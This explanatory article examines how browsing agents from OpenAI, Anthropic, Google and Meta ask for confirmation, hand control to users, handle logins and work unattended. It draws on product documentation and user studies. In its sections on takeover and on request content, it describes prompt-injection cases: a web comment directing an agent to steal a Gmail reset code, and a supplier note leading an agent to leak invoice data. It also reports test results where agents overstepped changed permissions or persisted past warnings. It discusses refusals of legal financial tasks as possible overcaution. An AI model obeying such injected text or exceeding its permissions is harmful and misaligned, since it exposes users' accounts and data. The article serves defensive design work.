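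When Google launched auto browse in its browser, it said the feature would ask for confirmation before completing a purchase, The Decoder reported. By April 2026, Google listed finalising a financial transaction as something the user might have to take over. The product may have changed less than the wording, since a pause at the checkout could fit either description. It is still worth specifying in a written policy which one applies, because the agent presses the button after a confirmation, whereas a takeover leaves that to the user.

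The payments industry seems to expect confirmation, at least for now. Visa told Fortune that it expects most agent transactions to involve a person at first, with the agent asking the consumer to approve the purchase through a notification. This fits OpenAI's rule. It is also easier for the user than takeover, because they can approve the purchase on a phone without opening the shop's website.

### How the financial limits have moved

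Like Operator before it, ChatGPT agent refused bank transfers. An OpenAI spokesperson told Keegan, in *OpenAI’s new “agent” is here to help you buy tuxedos* (July 2025), that the company had trained the agent to refuse high-risk tasks like banking "for now". AARP, the American organisation for older people, quoted OpenAI's promise that the agent would "actively refuse high-risk tasks such as bank transfers".

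It is unclear whether ChatGPT's current agents still refuse to make transfers on a bank's website, but OpenAI has kept a similar limit in a related feature. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI let users connect their bank accounts to ChatGPT in May 2026 for help with budgeting and planning, and said that ChatGPT could not make any changes to the accounts. The feature is a data connection, not a browsing agent, but it shows that OpenAI was willing to let ChatGPT read financial records well before letting it move money.

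OpenAI has relaxed its limits on signing in. In an earlier version of *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it told users to keep tasks to public websites that required neither sign-in nor payment. By August 2026, it was directing users to a secure sign-in process, though it still told them never to paste passwords or payment details into the conversation. A product needs a rule about bank transfers once it can sign in to accounts, and OpenAI's statements about confirming purchases don't provide one.

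Anthropic was at first stricter than OpenAI about financial websites. Claude for Chrome couldn't open them at all during its pilot, whereas ChatGPT agent could open banking sites in watch mode. The agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser similarly pauses on certain sensitive sites, including those of financial institutions, to make sure the user is watching. Claude in Chrome now asks before it opens a financial site. With permission, it can look for a payment in a user's bank account, but transactions and trades remain banned. Anthropic still strongly advises against using it to manage financial accounts.

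Blocking whole sites was easier to enforce than blocking transactions, because the extension could check the address before Claude saw the page. The newer rule lets people do more, such as checking whether a refund has arrived, but it works only if Claude or the automatic review recognises a transaction. Claude will also read whatever else is on the page, and Anthropic warns that Claude's screenshots include anything visible in a tab it is working in.

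Anthropic has since relaxed its rule on deletions. On 30 August 2026, it still prohibited permanent deletions, including emptying the trash and deleting emails, files or messages. By 12 November, Claude could do all of these with explicit permission. The ban addressed a known risk, since one of the attacks in Anthropic's 2025 tests tricked Claude into deleting a user's email, but it also ruled out clearing an inbox, an obvious job for a browsing agent. Asking for permission is a reasonable compromise because users can usually tell whether they requested a deletion.

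Anthropic's new rule requires explicit permission for permanent deletions in every mode, but it is unclear how this works in "Skip all approvals" mode, where Claude doesn't pause to ask. Perhaps the original request counts as permission. If so, "delete my old newsletters" might be enough to start a permanent deletion before the user sees which newsletters would be deleted. A confirmation policy should state, as OpenAI's levels do, whether "explicit permission" means a new answer or an earlier instruction.

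### Refusing what the user plainly asks for

Some agents refuse tasks that users could legally do themselves in a few minutes, such as bank transfers. One argument for refusing is that the loss could be large if a confirmation fails. A thief also has less to gain from hijacking an agent that never moves money. The user gives up some convenience but can still make the transfer by hand.

These benefits depend on the refusal working. In OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT agent refused 89% of requests for high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers, while two versions of the older Operator refused 92% and 98%. In a separate test of actions that required confirmation, ChatGPT agent asked before every financial transaction. The two tests covered different requests, and the refusal figure doesn't mean that 11% of transfers would have gone through without a question. Even so, designers shouldn't assume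 that a model is more reliable at refusing than at asking. An agent that is supposed to refuse transfers should also have to ask for confirmation before making any that it fails to refuse.

The argument against refusal is that the money belongs to the user. Refusing a clear, legal instruction is hard to reconcile with the Model Spec's respect for the user's final decision. Refusal also affects people unequally, since someone who relies on an agent because a disability makes websites hard to use may be unable to do the last step by hand. Other users may switch to an agent with weaker safeguards, which would leave them less protected than if the first agent had asked a well-designed question.

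Broad categories make the problem worse. Anthropic's ban on purchases and financial transactions applies equally to a three-euro bus ticket and the deposit on a house. For the bus ticket, the possible loss from a mistake is about as small as the convenience gained, so a confirmation seems sufficient. Futurism complained in 2025 that even Operator's confirmations undermined the idea of an agent acting on the user's behalf. That objection is stronger against a rule that leaves every payment to the user than against a quick check before paying, which is more useful than Futurism allowed.

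#### Stock trading

Developers have good reason to be careful with trades because of the risk of error. If a user asks to sell 100 shares and the agent types 1,000, the sale may go through within seconds, and buying the shares back could cost more. A confirmation would help if the user noticed the extra zero. It works less well when the user is away, because the price may have changed by the time they answer.

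A well-specified order leaves the agent little to decide. For example, "Sell 100 shares if the price is at least 40 euros" fixes the number and sets a minimum price. Refusing such an order protects mainly against typing errors and attacks, so the case for refusal should weaken as developers reduce both. "Invest my savings wisely", however, leaves the agent to choose the investments. A designer could reasonably have the agent refuse this second request and carry out the first after a confirmation.

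Anthropic refuses both. It also bars Claude in Chrome from giving investment or financial advice, so Claude may neither place a trade nor recommend one. The two companies differ more on discussing money than on moving it, since OpenAI promotes ChatGPT's bank connection as a help with financial planning.

#### Gambling

The risk of error is a much weaker reason to refuse a small bet. If a user asks an agent to put five euros on a named team at a particular betting site, the user can lose at most five euros on the bet and has specified everything that matters. The agent does the same work as it would for a purchase of the same value. Yet OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse gambling, and it refused in 97% of OpenAI's tests of disallowed financial tasks. To buy a far more expensive pair of shoes, it only had to ask the user first.

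Refusing to gamble therefore needs a different justification. Gambling laws vary by country and set age limits, and a general-purpose agent may not have its user's age or location. Gambling can also be addictive, and an agent that placed bets on request would make repeated betting easier. Neither problem depends on how accurately the agent clicks, so better models won't remove them. Google's sample rules for developers let the agent gamble once the user confirms, which leaves the legal checks to the developer and the betting site.

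A policy should record the reason for each refusal, because the reason determines what would justify lifting the refusal. Before allowing trades, a developer could look for a lower error rate and better resistance to attacks. To allow gambling, the developer would need reliable checks on age and location, and perhaps spending limits.

#### Alternatives to a complete refusal

Takeover is often a better choice for high-value actions. The agent can find the payment page and fill in the details, and the user can then check them on the bank's page before pressing the button. This offers some protection against a misleading confirmation question, because the user no longer has to rely on the agent's description. It doesn't help if the user presses the button without reading. It also requires the user to be available, which is usually acceptable for a rare and expensive transaction.

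The business that receives the payment could also enforce the user's limits. An August 2026 article in Fortune proposes that the agent's provider record the rule the user approved in a digitally signed authorisation, which the retailer would check at checkout. If the user had prohibited purchases, the retailer would stop the sale even if the agent had full access to the account. A bank transfer could require a fresh confirmation. If the agent passed part of the job to another agent, the original limits would still apply.

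This proposal has an advantage because the check doesn't depend on the model recognising a button or resisting an attack. A user could allow bus tickets and groceries, set a limit for each, and require a new approval for anything else. Retailers and banks would first have to adopt a common system. The signed rule would also have to reflect what the user wanted, because a retailer can verify that an order for shoes is under 100 euros but can't tell whether the user wanted a different pair.

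## Timing and wording the request for confirmation

After deciding which actions need confirmation, a designer must decide when the agent asks and what it tells the user. The agent can ask the user to approve a plan at the start, or it can ask immediately before each risky action. Claude in Chrome's manual mode uses the first design, and OpenAI recommends the second to developers.

### Approving a plan or a step

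In manual mode, Claude writes a plan that lists the websites it will use and the approach it will take. The user clicks "Approve plan" or "Make changes". According to Anthropic, once the user approves, Claude works independently within the plan. It asks again before it uses a site the plan doesn't list, departs from the plan, downloads a file or enters sensitive information. Anthropic describes manual mode both as asking before each action and as letting Claude act alone once the user has approved the plan, so it is unclear whether sending an email that the plan mentions needs its own approval.

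OpenAI tells developers that the agent should finish as much of the task as possible and ask for confirmation immediately before the next risky action. It shouldn't ask before starting if it can still make safe progress.

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a table for six on Friday and email the details to the other guests. A plan can show that the agent intends to use a particular booking site and the user's Gmail account, and to book before emailing anyone. The user can correct a wrong site or a misunderstood goal before anything happens. But the agent doesn't yet know that the only free table is at 21:30, or that the restaurant requires a deposit of 20 euros a head, and it hasn't written the email. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the general point that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a single action.

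With step approval, the user sees the time and the deposit before the agent books, and the text and addresses before it sends the email. But the user may not learn about the choices the agent made earlier. It may have passed over four other restaurants that suited the group equally well without asking, because choosing a restaurant isn't a risky action. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of people supervising agents on manipulative websites, found that Operator asked before placing an order but frustrated participants by choosing among several valid options without consulting them. Step approval also comes late, so if the agent has misread the request, the user may find out only after it has done most of the work.

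An agent can use both a plan preview and step confirmation, since they catch different mistakes. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) treats them as separate safeguards. The preview shows the intended workflow, and step confirmation is for actions that are irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's ordinary scope.

### Experiments with plans and checkpoints

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested 248 people in four groups, who could edit the agent's plan, correct each step during execution, do both or do neither. The six simulated tasks included repaying a credit card and setting an alarm. Involvement helped people repair flawed plans and fix errors during execution, but it didn't make them better at judging when to trust the agent, apparently because a wrong plan could look plausible. On some tasks, involvement made the plan worse. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo,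 an old model that probably made more planning mistakes than current ones do. The three tasks with flawed plans were also the three with the highest stakes, so the experiment can't show whether people check a plan more carefully when more is at risk.

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four oversight designs with 48 participants, using agents on the live web. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based designs, but these designs didn't improve participants' ability to correct such actions to the same degree once they were visible. Whether participants stepped in depended partly on whether they recognised that a risky moment needed their judgement. This supports asking again at the point of risk, even when the user has approved a good plan, because the request alerts the user that their judgement is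 needed.

Planning may also help by prompting users to state their requirements, a benefit largely separate from approval. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan mode built for a spreadsheet agent at Microsoft. The agent doesn't browse the web, but the study recorded in unusual detail what people do with a plan. Each of the 24 participants completed one task with the plan mode and another without it. The agent first asked clarifying questions, then proposed a plan of at most seven one-sentence steps. Participants answered 88 of the 99 questions, and 44% of the requirements they expressed came in those answers. Only 10 of the 24 changed the first plan, and two edited it directly.

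The plan mode took longer, averaging 10.4 minutes per task compared with 8.8. The finished spreadsheets were similar, but participants preferred the plan mode and made fewer corrections afterwards. It is hard to tell whether the other 14 participants left the plan alone because it was good or because they didn't examine it closely, though there is some reason to suspect the second. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research on coding agents in which experienced developers treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do.

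The main evidence against leaving confirmation until the end of a task comes from Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*. They first watched eight people use ChatGPT agent, the Manus agent and a tool called Browser Use. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. When something had gone wrong, participants typically read the history from the beginning, found the error, corrected it and had the agent redo the later steps. Participants didn't much like checking every step either, and one would rather have done the whole task by hand.

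The researchers used this pattern to build a model that places checkpoints where they minimise the expected time for the whole task. Each checkpoint takes up some of the user's time, but having fewer means more work to redo after an error. The trade-off matters on long tasks because errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time would complete 30 steps without an error only about 40% of the time. In a second study, 48 people tried both the model's checkpoints and a single check at the end. The model's checkpoints cut the average completion time by 13.54%, and 39 participants preferred them.

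These checkpoints were for confirming that the work so far was correct, whereas OpenAI's rule is about permission for a risky action. The two are compatible if the agent asks about preferences early and for permission late. For the restaurant booking, it could ask at the start whether 21:30 would be too late, check the choice of restaurant once it has a shortlist, and ask for approval when the deposit is due. If the agent also applied OpenAI's advice not to "ask early" to its clarifying questions, it would waste a lot of the user's time.

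### Personal data and grouped requests

OpenAI makes one exception to its rule against asking early. The agent must ask before it types sensitive data into a form, because typing the data already counts as sending it. The agent must also ask before it opens a link that contains sensitive data, such as a pharmacy search link that includes the user's postcode and the name of a medicine, because the site receives that information as soon as the link is opened.

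OpenAI's definition of sensitive data is broad enough to include contact details, browsing history and precise location, as well as passwords, medical information and government identifiers. An agent that applied the definition strictly would ask before entering an email address to join a mailing list. The user can avoid the interruption by giving narrow, specific consent in the original request. For example, "Order these shoes from this shop and use my home address for delivery" identifies the data, the recipient and the purpose. "Order these shoes from whoever is cheapest" doesn't identify the recipient, so the agent should ask once it has chosen a shop. If a form requires something the user hasn't supplied, such as a date of birth, the agent must not guess it.

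*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that, like OpenAI's agent, can require approval before it types. A separate check decides whether an action needs approval, and typing potentially sensitive information is one example of an action that does.

Asking at every risky step could still produce many questions, so OpenAI lets the agent group several actions into one request if they are about to happen and are well defined. The request must not include unclear future steps. For example, an agent that has written three emails and is ready to send them can show all three and ask once. It can't ask in advance for permission to answer replies, because nobody knows what they will say. A practical test is whether the agent could already fill in every detail the user would want to check.

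Under the same test, an online order may need two requests. The agent asks before it types the delivery address, but the shop may not calculate the delivery charge until it has the address. The user can't sensibly approve the payment at that point because the total is still unknown. If the charge is fixed and the agent already has the total, it can ask for both approvals at once.

A grouped request should let the user approve some of the actions and reject the others. Otherwise, someone who dislikes one of three emails must either accept all three or start again.

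By OpenAI's standard, approving a plan doesn't count as consent to its risky actions, because some of their details are still unclear. Anthropic's design partly addresses this by having Claude ask again before downloads and before entering sensitive information. A designer who uses plans should also have the agent ask again before any action whose price, wording or recipient it will only discover later.

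### What the request should state

OpenAI tells developers that a request should explain the action, the risk, and how the agent will apply the data or change. When the action shares sensitive data, the request should also state which data, who will receive it and why. OpenAI wrote this guidance after releasing Operator, but the two example requests in Operator's system card are still a useful test of it.

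In the first, a user asked Operator to email someone and request a password reset. OpenAI reports that Operator said it had drafted the email to that recipient "requesting a password reset for your account" and asked whether to send it. The timing was right because Operator had written the draft but not sent it. The request stated the action, recipient and purpose, and the user could read the draft in the browser. It didn't mention any risk or which account details the email would disclose. This is adequate for a routine message to a support address that the user had chosen, but it would be much weaker as a phone notification, where the user might see only the question. If the email is short, the agent should include its text in the request.

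The second example is worse. A user asked Operator to delete all emails with the label "GitHub Notifications", which are automated messages from a site where programmers share code. Operator replied that it had selected all the emails with that label and was "about to delete them", and asked whether to proceed. The user doesn't learn how many emails would be deleted, what they are, or whether they could be recovered. According to OpenAI's description of the accompanying screenshot, two emails were selected and a team meeting email was visible in the inbox. The user can't tell from the request whether the meeting email is one of the two.

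If it was, and the other was a report on a piece of software, Operator could have written:

> Delete 2 emails labelled "GitHub Notifications"? One is an automated software report. The other is about a team meeting, so you may want to keep it. Both will go to the bin, and you can restore them for 30 days.

The user could then choose to delete both, delete only the report, or keep both. The agent can't describe each of 4,000 emails, but it can give their number and date range and point out anything that looks out of place, such as messages from a person among the automated ones.

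*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* gives another reason to put the facts in the request itself. Participants watched the agent's written plan on one side of the screen and its live actions on the other. Eight described switching between the two, and they often missed actions because the page changed so quickly.

Some approval requests from coding agents and other agents that run typed commands show the user an action without its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the approval request showed a command but didn't explain what it would do to the files. One such command ran a script, so a user who approved it was approving whatever the script contained. A browsing agent that asks "Click Continue?" also fails to tell the user what the action will do.

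### Tests of what the request contains

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the content of a request affects people's decisions. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Malicious text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send this file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can detect the problem only by connecting the file's contents with the original instruction.

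The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and divided them equally among four versions of the request. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions. The third and fourth versions contained the same facts, but the fourth linked the relevant events to the action with a short statement of the combined effect, such as that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows.

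| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's original instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

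Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts, and the benefit of rearranging those facts is uncertain. After adjustment, the fourth version reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range was from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When the violation depended on a connection across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each version. Half of the requests were unsafe, a far higher share than real users would see, so the participants may have been unusually suspicious.

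The better requests also took about twice as long to answer as the short description. The extra time is reasonable for a bank transfer or a message containing company records, but probably not for a cheap, refundable order. Repeating a restriction the user has set adds only a line, though, and the results suggest that any request should include it when there is one. For example, "You asked me to send totals only. This file contains individual invoices" is hard to misread.

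More detail doesn't always lead to better decisions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of how people check a computer-use agent's answers. With a long list of steps and summaries, participants missed small errors that had a large effect on the result. A redesigned display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but it didn't make them meaningfully more accurate. Designers should therefore test new confirmation requests on wrong actions and count how many people approve them, because users' confidence is a poor measure of their accuracy.

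The request also has to be accurate. Operator's request about the survey had a clear action and purpose, but it wrongly described an attacker's email as coming "from you". Hossain and colleagues took the details from a separate record of what the agent had done, not from the agent's own account. This is harder for a browsing agent, because a record of clicks doesn't show what each button meant. The software around the model could at least add the page's real address and a screenshot of the final form, which the model can't misdescribe.

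### What counts as permission

OpenAI treats what the user types as a valid statement of what they want, even when the request is risky. The agent can use text in a web page, email or uploaded file as information but not as authorisation for an action, even if the text looks urgent or is presented as overriding the agent's rules.

The difficult cases arise when the user refers to someone else's text. Suppose a user uploads a letter from a landlord and writes "Fill in the form this letter asks for". The user has authorised the form, and the letter supplies the details. If the landlord also asks for three months of bank statements, the agent should ask before sending them, because the user mentioned only a form. "Do everything in this letter" is broader, but it doesn't meet OpenAI's requirement of specific consent for sharing financial data. The agent can list the landlord's requests and let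 the user choose.

Permission applies only to the action the user saw. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking again if the details change after approval. If a user approves an order for 89 euros and the total rises to 99 before the agent presses the button, the earlier approval doesn't cover the new total.

Users can also give permission in advance through general rules. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested such rules with 113 Americans who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as buying travel insurance or reading the user's bank transactions, went beyond the assigned tasks. One group decided whether to approve each action, another decided only the cases a model referred to them, and a third first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action.

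The group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the unassigned actions than the group that approved everything individually. The rules settled few decisions in advance, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. When the agent asked about an unassigned action, they approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw every action. Perhaps they assumed that their rules had already filtered out anything questionable. Yan assigned some of the later recruits directly to the rules group, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Some participants may also have wanted the insurance, especially as the money wasn't real. All three groups saw plain descriptions that included the data, recipient or amount involved, yet even the group that saw every action approved about two in five of the unassigned ones. Clear descriptions therefore don't reliably lead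 people to refuse actions they hadn't asked for. The agent could also tell the user when an action goes beyond the original task: "You didn't ask for travel insurance. Add it for $12?"

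## Handing control to the user, and working while the user is away

A request for confirmation has no effect until someone reads it. In a takeover, the user also has to do part of the task themselves, and in watch mode they have to stay present while the agent works. Newer agents run in the background, so the user may be asleep when the agent reaches a step it can't take alone.

### Taking over at a login page

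Suppose a user asked ChatGPT agent to download last month's electricity bill. According to OpenAI, the login worked as follows:

1. The agent reached the supplier's login page, paused and asked the user to take control.
2. The user chose "Take over browser" from a menu and began operating the agent's browser, which ran on a remote computer.
3. The user typed the username and password. The software took no screenshots during this time, so the model had no picture of the page to read.
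4. The user returned control, and the agent tried to continue from where it had stopped.

The last step could fail, in which case the agent might have to set up the run again or ask for another takeover.

The privacy protection ended when the user returned control. The agent resumed taking screenshots, which it needed to see the page. In an electricity account, these might show the user's address, payment history and part of a bank account number. The website also left a cookie, a small file that keeps a browser logged in. OpenAI kept cookies between sessions, so the agent could return to the account the following week without asking for the password.

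OpenAI stores the screenshots with the conversation and removes them from its systems within 90 days after the user deletes it. A limited number of staff and outside contractors may look at this material to investigate abuse or a security incident, answer a support request, handle legal matters or improve the company's models. Users can opt out of having their data used to improve models, and by default OpenAI doesn't train its models on business customers' data. A takeover therefore kept the password private, but OpenAI could still store and review what the agent saw after the login.

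It also didn't stop an attacker from misusing the account. OpenAI describes a user who asks the agent to choose a restaurant after checking their calendar and recent emails. A web page contains a malicious comment with instructions for the agent to find a password reset code in the user's Gmail and send it to another site. An attacker with that code doesn't need the old password, so OpenAI advised users to log in only to the accounts a task required and to clear the remote browser's data after a sensitive session.

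### Signing in without a takeover

In the cloud browser, OpenAI has replaced takeover with a secure form for most logins. ChatGPT pauses at the login page and shows the form, where the user enters a username, a password and any security code. OpenAI says that the username and password go directly to the remote browser, that the model can't see them, and that ChatGPT doesn't store them. OpenAI introduced the form in August 2026. Notebookcheck pointed out that shortly before then, OpenAI's documentation still ruled out logins and password managers.

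On a phone, a form is easier to use than a remote browser, but it creates a new opportunity for phishing. If the agent has followed a link to a fake bank, the user may trust the form because it appears inside ChatGPT. OpenAI has a second model check each sign-in request for signs of deception before the user sees it. The user can also read the website's address, preview the form and inspect the live page. The address is worth checking even when the form looks right, because a fake site can copy a bank's design but not its address.

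When the agent gets stuck, ChatGPT can still ask the user to take control on a phone or computer, and the user can request a link to the browser at any time. Takeover doesn't always work. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* describes the reviewer being asked to take over and finding the interface frozen. A confirmation policy that relies on takeover should also cover failed takeovers, for example by having the agent save its progress and give the user the page's address to open in their own browser.

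Since 2 December 2026, users of dots haven't needed to type their passwords. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), an article on a security-news site, reports that a dot can use a saved login once the user approves. If the login is in 1Password, the model doesn't see the password.

After the user approves one sign-in, the dot stays signed in until the website ends the session or the user clears the cookies. Someone who approves a login to download one bill may therefore have given the dot access for later, unrelated tasks without realizing it. Few people will remember to clear the cookies after each task, so an option to sign in for the current task only would be more convenient.

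Users of OpenAI's Atlas browser may already be logged in to many sites, so OpenAI offers a logged-out mode, in which the agent ignores existing cookies and can't use any of the user's online accounts without specific approval. This mode suits tasks that don't need an account, such as comparing prices.

### Watch mode and what became of it

OpenAI introduced watch mode with Operator for websites where a mistake could do more harm than usual. It gave the example of email, where it saw an increased risk that Operator would accidentally share sensitive information. When the user stopped watching, Operator paused and displayed a warning. In OpenAI's illustration, the warning included an instruction to monitor mail.google.com, a suggestion to enlarge the browser view, and two options, "Keep paused" and "Monitor task".

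ChatGPT agent used a broader version of watch mode, which stayed on for the rest of the run once the agent entered a sensitive context, such as a logged-in email or bank account, even if it then moved to an ordinary website. OpenAI didn't explain the extension, but it makes sense as a defence against prompt injection. An agent that has read someone's inbox still has that information when it opens the next page, where an attacker's text could trick it into passing the information on.

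In July 2025, OpenAI said it might revisit watch mode as it improved its other safeguards and learned from how people used the product. It kept a version of watch mode in Atlas for specific sensitive sites.

In the cloud browser, ChatGPT can instead continue after the user closes their computer or turns off their phone, and it pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. OpenAI doesn't mention watch mode on the help page, although the suggested tasks include comparing plans in a utility account and updating records in accounting software. It also doesn't explain the change in approach there, or specify whether the user would still have to watch on a bank's website.

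Better defences against injection may have contributed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of attacks placed in outside content in automated tests, up from 96.23%. But the cloud browser was accepting logins before OpenAI released that model in September 2026. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI wanted a product people could leave running without watching it.

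### A task that runs for an hour

Suppose a freelance translator asks an agent to match 60 invoices with the payment notices in her inbox, update her accounts and send reminders to clients who haven't paid. An hour is a realistic estimate. When OpenAI simulated running times on the long office tasks of OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task and the older GPT-5.6 Sol about 75.

If ChatGPT agent opened the inbox five minutes into the job, the translator would have to watch for the remaining 55 minutes. She couldn't translate in the meantime, because the agent would pause if she left the conversation, so she would save some clicking but hardly any time. If the agent could leave the inbox until the last ten minutes, she would have to watch only then. An agent with a watch mode should therefore visit sensitive sites as late as it can, and tell the user when it is about to do so.

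An agent that only asks for confirmation would need much less of her attention. If it asked three questions and each took her 20 seconds to answer, she would spend one minute on the job. But if she took 20 minutes to notice each question and the agent did nothing in the meantime, the job would take two hours. The agent can avoid most of that delay by matching all the invoices and drafting every reminder first, then asking once for permission to send them.

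Unlike confirmation, watch mode lets the user catch mistakes the policy didn't anticipate. For instance, the agent might credit a payment to the wrong client, and no rule would make it ask before typing a number into a spreadsheet. However, the translator is unlikely to notice one wrong entry while watching pages change for 55 minutes. A list of changed records at the end would be a better safeguard, if she can undo the changes and the agent hasn't yet sent any reminders based on them.

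### What dots may do unprompted

Requiring the user's presence is even harder with OpenAI's dots, because they choose some of their own tasks. On 29 September 2026, the day it launched dots, OpenAI added an appendix about them to the GPT-6 Astra system card. OpenAI says it wrote a custom confirmation policy for dots to account for their proactive, long-running work. The appendix doesn't include the policy's text, but press reports and OpenAI's other statements give the main rules.

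A dot may read the user's connected apps without being asked. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that a dot "looks for ways to help in the background" using read-only tools. This limit is sensible because a read-only tool can't send a message or delete a file, even if an attacker's text misleads the model.

A dot often needs the user's approval to act on what it has found. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that dots ask before sensitive actions. In an example from OpenAI that Reynar quotes, a dot noticed that an early tester had forgotten to invoice a publication. It prepared the invoice without being asked and sent it after he approved.

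Users can change what a dot does on its own. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Custom Rules for setting these preferences and a separate check before a dot acts. Whether a dot can send an email unprompted may therefore vary by user.

OpenAI doesn't appear to let users remove every confirmation by telling the dot not to ask. Its testers tried to hijack dots by posing as colleagues, online marketplaces and other agents, and found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and sought confirmation. OpenAI then tightened the policy, which fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested, including ones where the user had told the dot never to ask permission and to work entirely on its own. OpenAI acknowledges that some vulnerabilities remain, but says attackers typically needed a lot of preparation, plus either a very permissive user or advanced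 techniques.

The policy also restricts dots from dealing with outside agents unless the user explicitly requests it. This will matter more as shops and airlines introduce their own agents, since a dot that negotiated freely could make promises without its user's knowledge.

#### Buying with ChatGPT Wallet

The rule on purchases is clearest for ChatGPT Wallet, a payment feature OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. The payment network then issues a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one. Wallet also keeps a record of what the user approved.

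Requiring the user's face or fingerprint is a stronger check than a confirmation in chat because the model can't supply either one. If text on a shop's page convinced a dot that the user had already agreed, the Wallet payment still wouldn't go through. The user could still approve the wrong item without reading the details.

Wallet doesn't cover every way a dot might pay. It is available only to adults in the United States who subscribe to ChatGPT Pro and have an eligible card, while OpenAI now offers dots worldwide on the cheaper Plus plan. A dot signed in to a shop may also find a card the shop has on file. In that case, the safeguard is presumably the ordinary confirmation before a payment, which depends on the model detecting that its next click will spend money.

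OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents user approval of every purchase as one of the product's main features, but Constantin reports that OpenAI expects people eventually to hand purchases over entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. This form of pre-approval would suit a weekly grocery order of up to 80 euros better than a search for a sofa, where the user will probably want to see the choice.

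### How well dots keep to their limits

Permission can change while a dot is working. A user might cancel a task halfway through, or a manager might withdraw access to a folder. OpenAI built several tests around such problems and reported these results for dots:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 16,600 malicious emails mixed with 33,400 harmless ones | No attack succeeded |
| 49 tasks in which permission, scope or another condition changed partway through | Passed 45, including all 17 with an explicit change of permission |
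| 151 tasks with misleading hints about what to do next | No misaligned behaviour |
| Seven related tasks in a row | Moderate overstepping in 8.6% of samples |
| Twelve related tasks in a row | Moderate overstepping in 19.7% of samples |

The email result is encouraging because OpenAI gave the attacking model the confirmation policy, which it could search for gaps. In the cases OpenAI inspected, dots often did not take the risky action and instead notified or asked the user.

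The last two rows are more worrying for an agent that someone keeps for months. In these tests, the limits often changed between tasks without the user saying so, and the dot had to work out the new limits from business records, earlier decisions and common sense. Adding five more tasks roughly doubled the rate of overstepping. OpenAI found no severe cases, and its examples of moderate ones are fairly mild, such as editing a shared document or carrying information between unrelated tasks. But twelve tasks may be only a few days' work for a dot. A simple remedy would be to let permission expire when the task ends, unless the user has made it a standing rule.

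The time available for a task seems to matter less. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra simulated time budgets from four minutes to a year. When a warning prohibited an action, the model persisted despite the warning in 17.2% of runs with the shortest budget and 15.0% with the longest. In a separate test where an automatic review could block actions, the model never completed a prohibited action at any time budget. The two tests used different tasks, so comparing their results doesn't measure exactly how much blocking helps. Even so, designers should prefer blocks to warnings when nobody is watching the agent.

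### Muse and scheduled tasks

Meta's Muse works similarly to dots, and Meta gives emails and purchases as examples of actions that need approval. Sentinel, the agent that checks Muse's actions, can also request approval, which is useful if Muse fails to recognise that it should ask. Meta's examples don't show how long a request stays open or whether Muse does other work while it waits, so both are worth checking when choosing between Muse and dots.

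Scheduled tasks are a simpler form of background work, because the user chooses the task and the time. ChatGPT agent could repeat a finished task every day, week or month. Watch mode would have made this awkward, since an agent that opened an inbox while the user was asleep would presumably have paused until they woke up. ChatGPT Work, which replaced ChatGPT agent, can also start a task when something happens, such as a particular email arriving. These tasks continue while the user is away, and the user can follow them by phone. According to the news report *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you*, OpenAI says that ChatGPT Work still waits for the user to "approve important actions".

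Scheduling a task authorises the agent to do it, but shouldn't count as approval for everything the task leads to. Suppose a user schedules a grocery order for every Thursday and approves the first one. By the second week, the shop may have raised its prices or substituted another product for the oats. Under the principle OpenAI gives developers, the agent should ask again, because the user couldn't have known those details when setting up the schedule. The agent should also run the task when the user is likely to be available, because an order it prepares at three in the morning may lose its delivery slot before the user wakes up to approve it.

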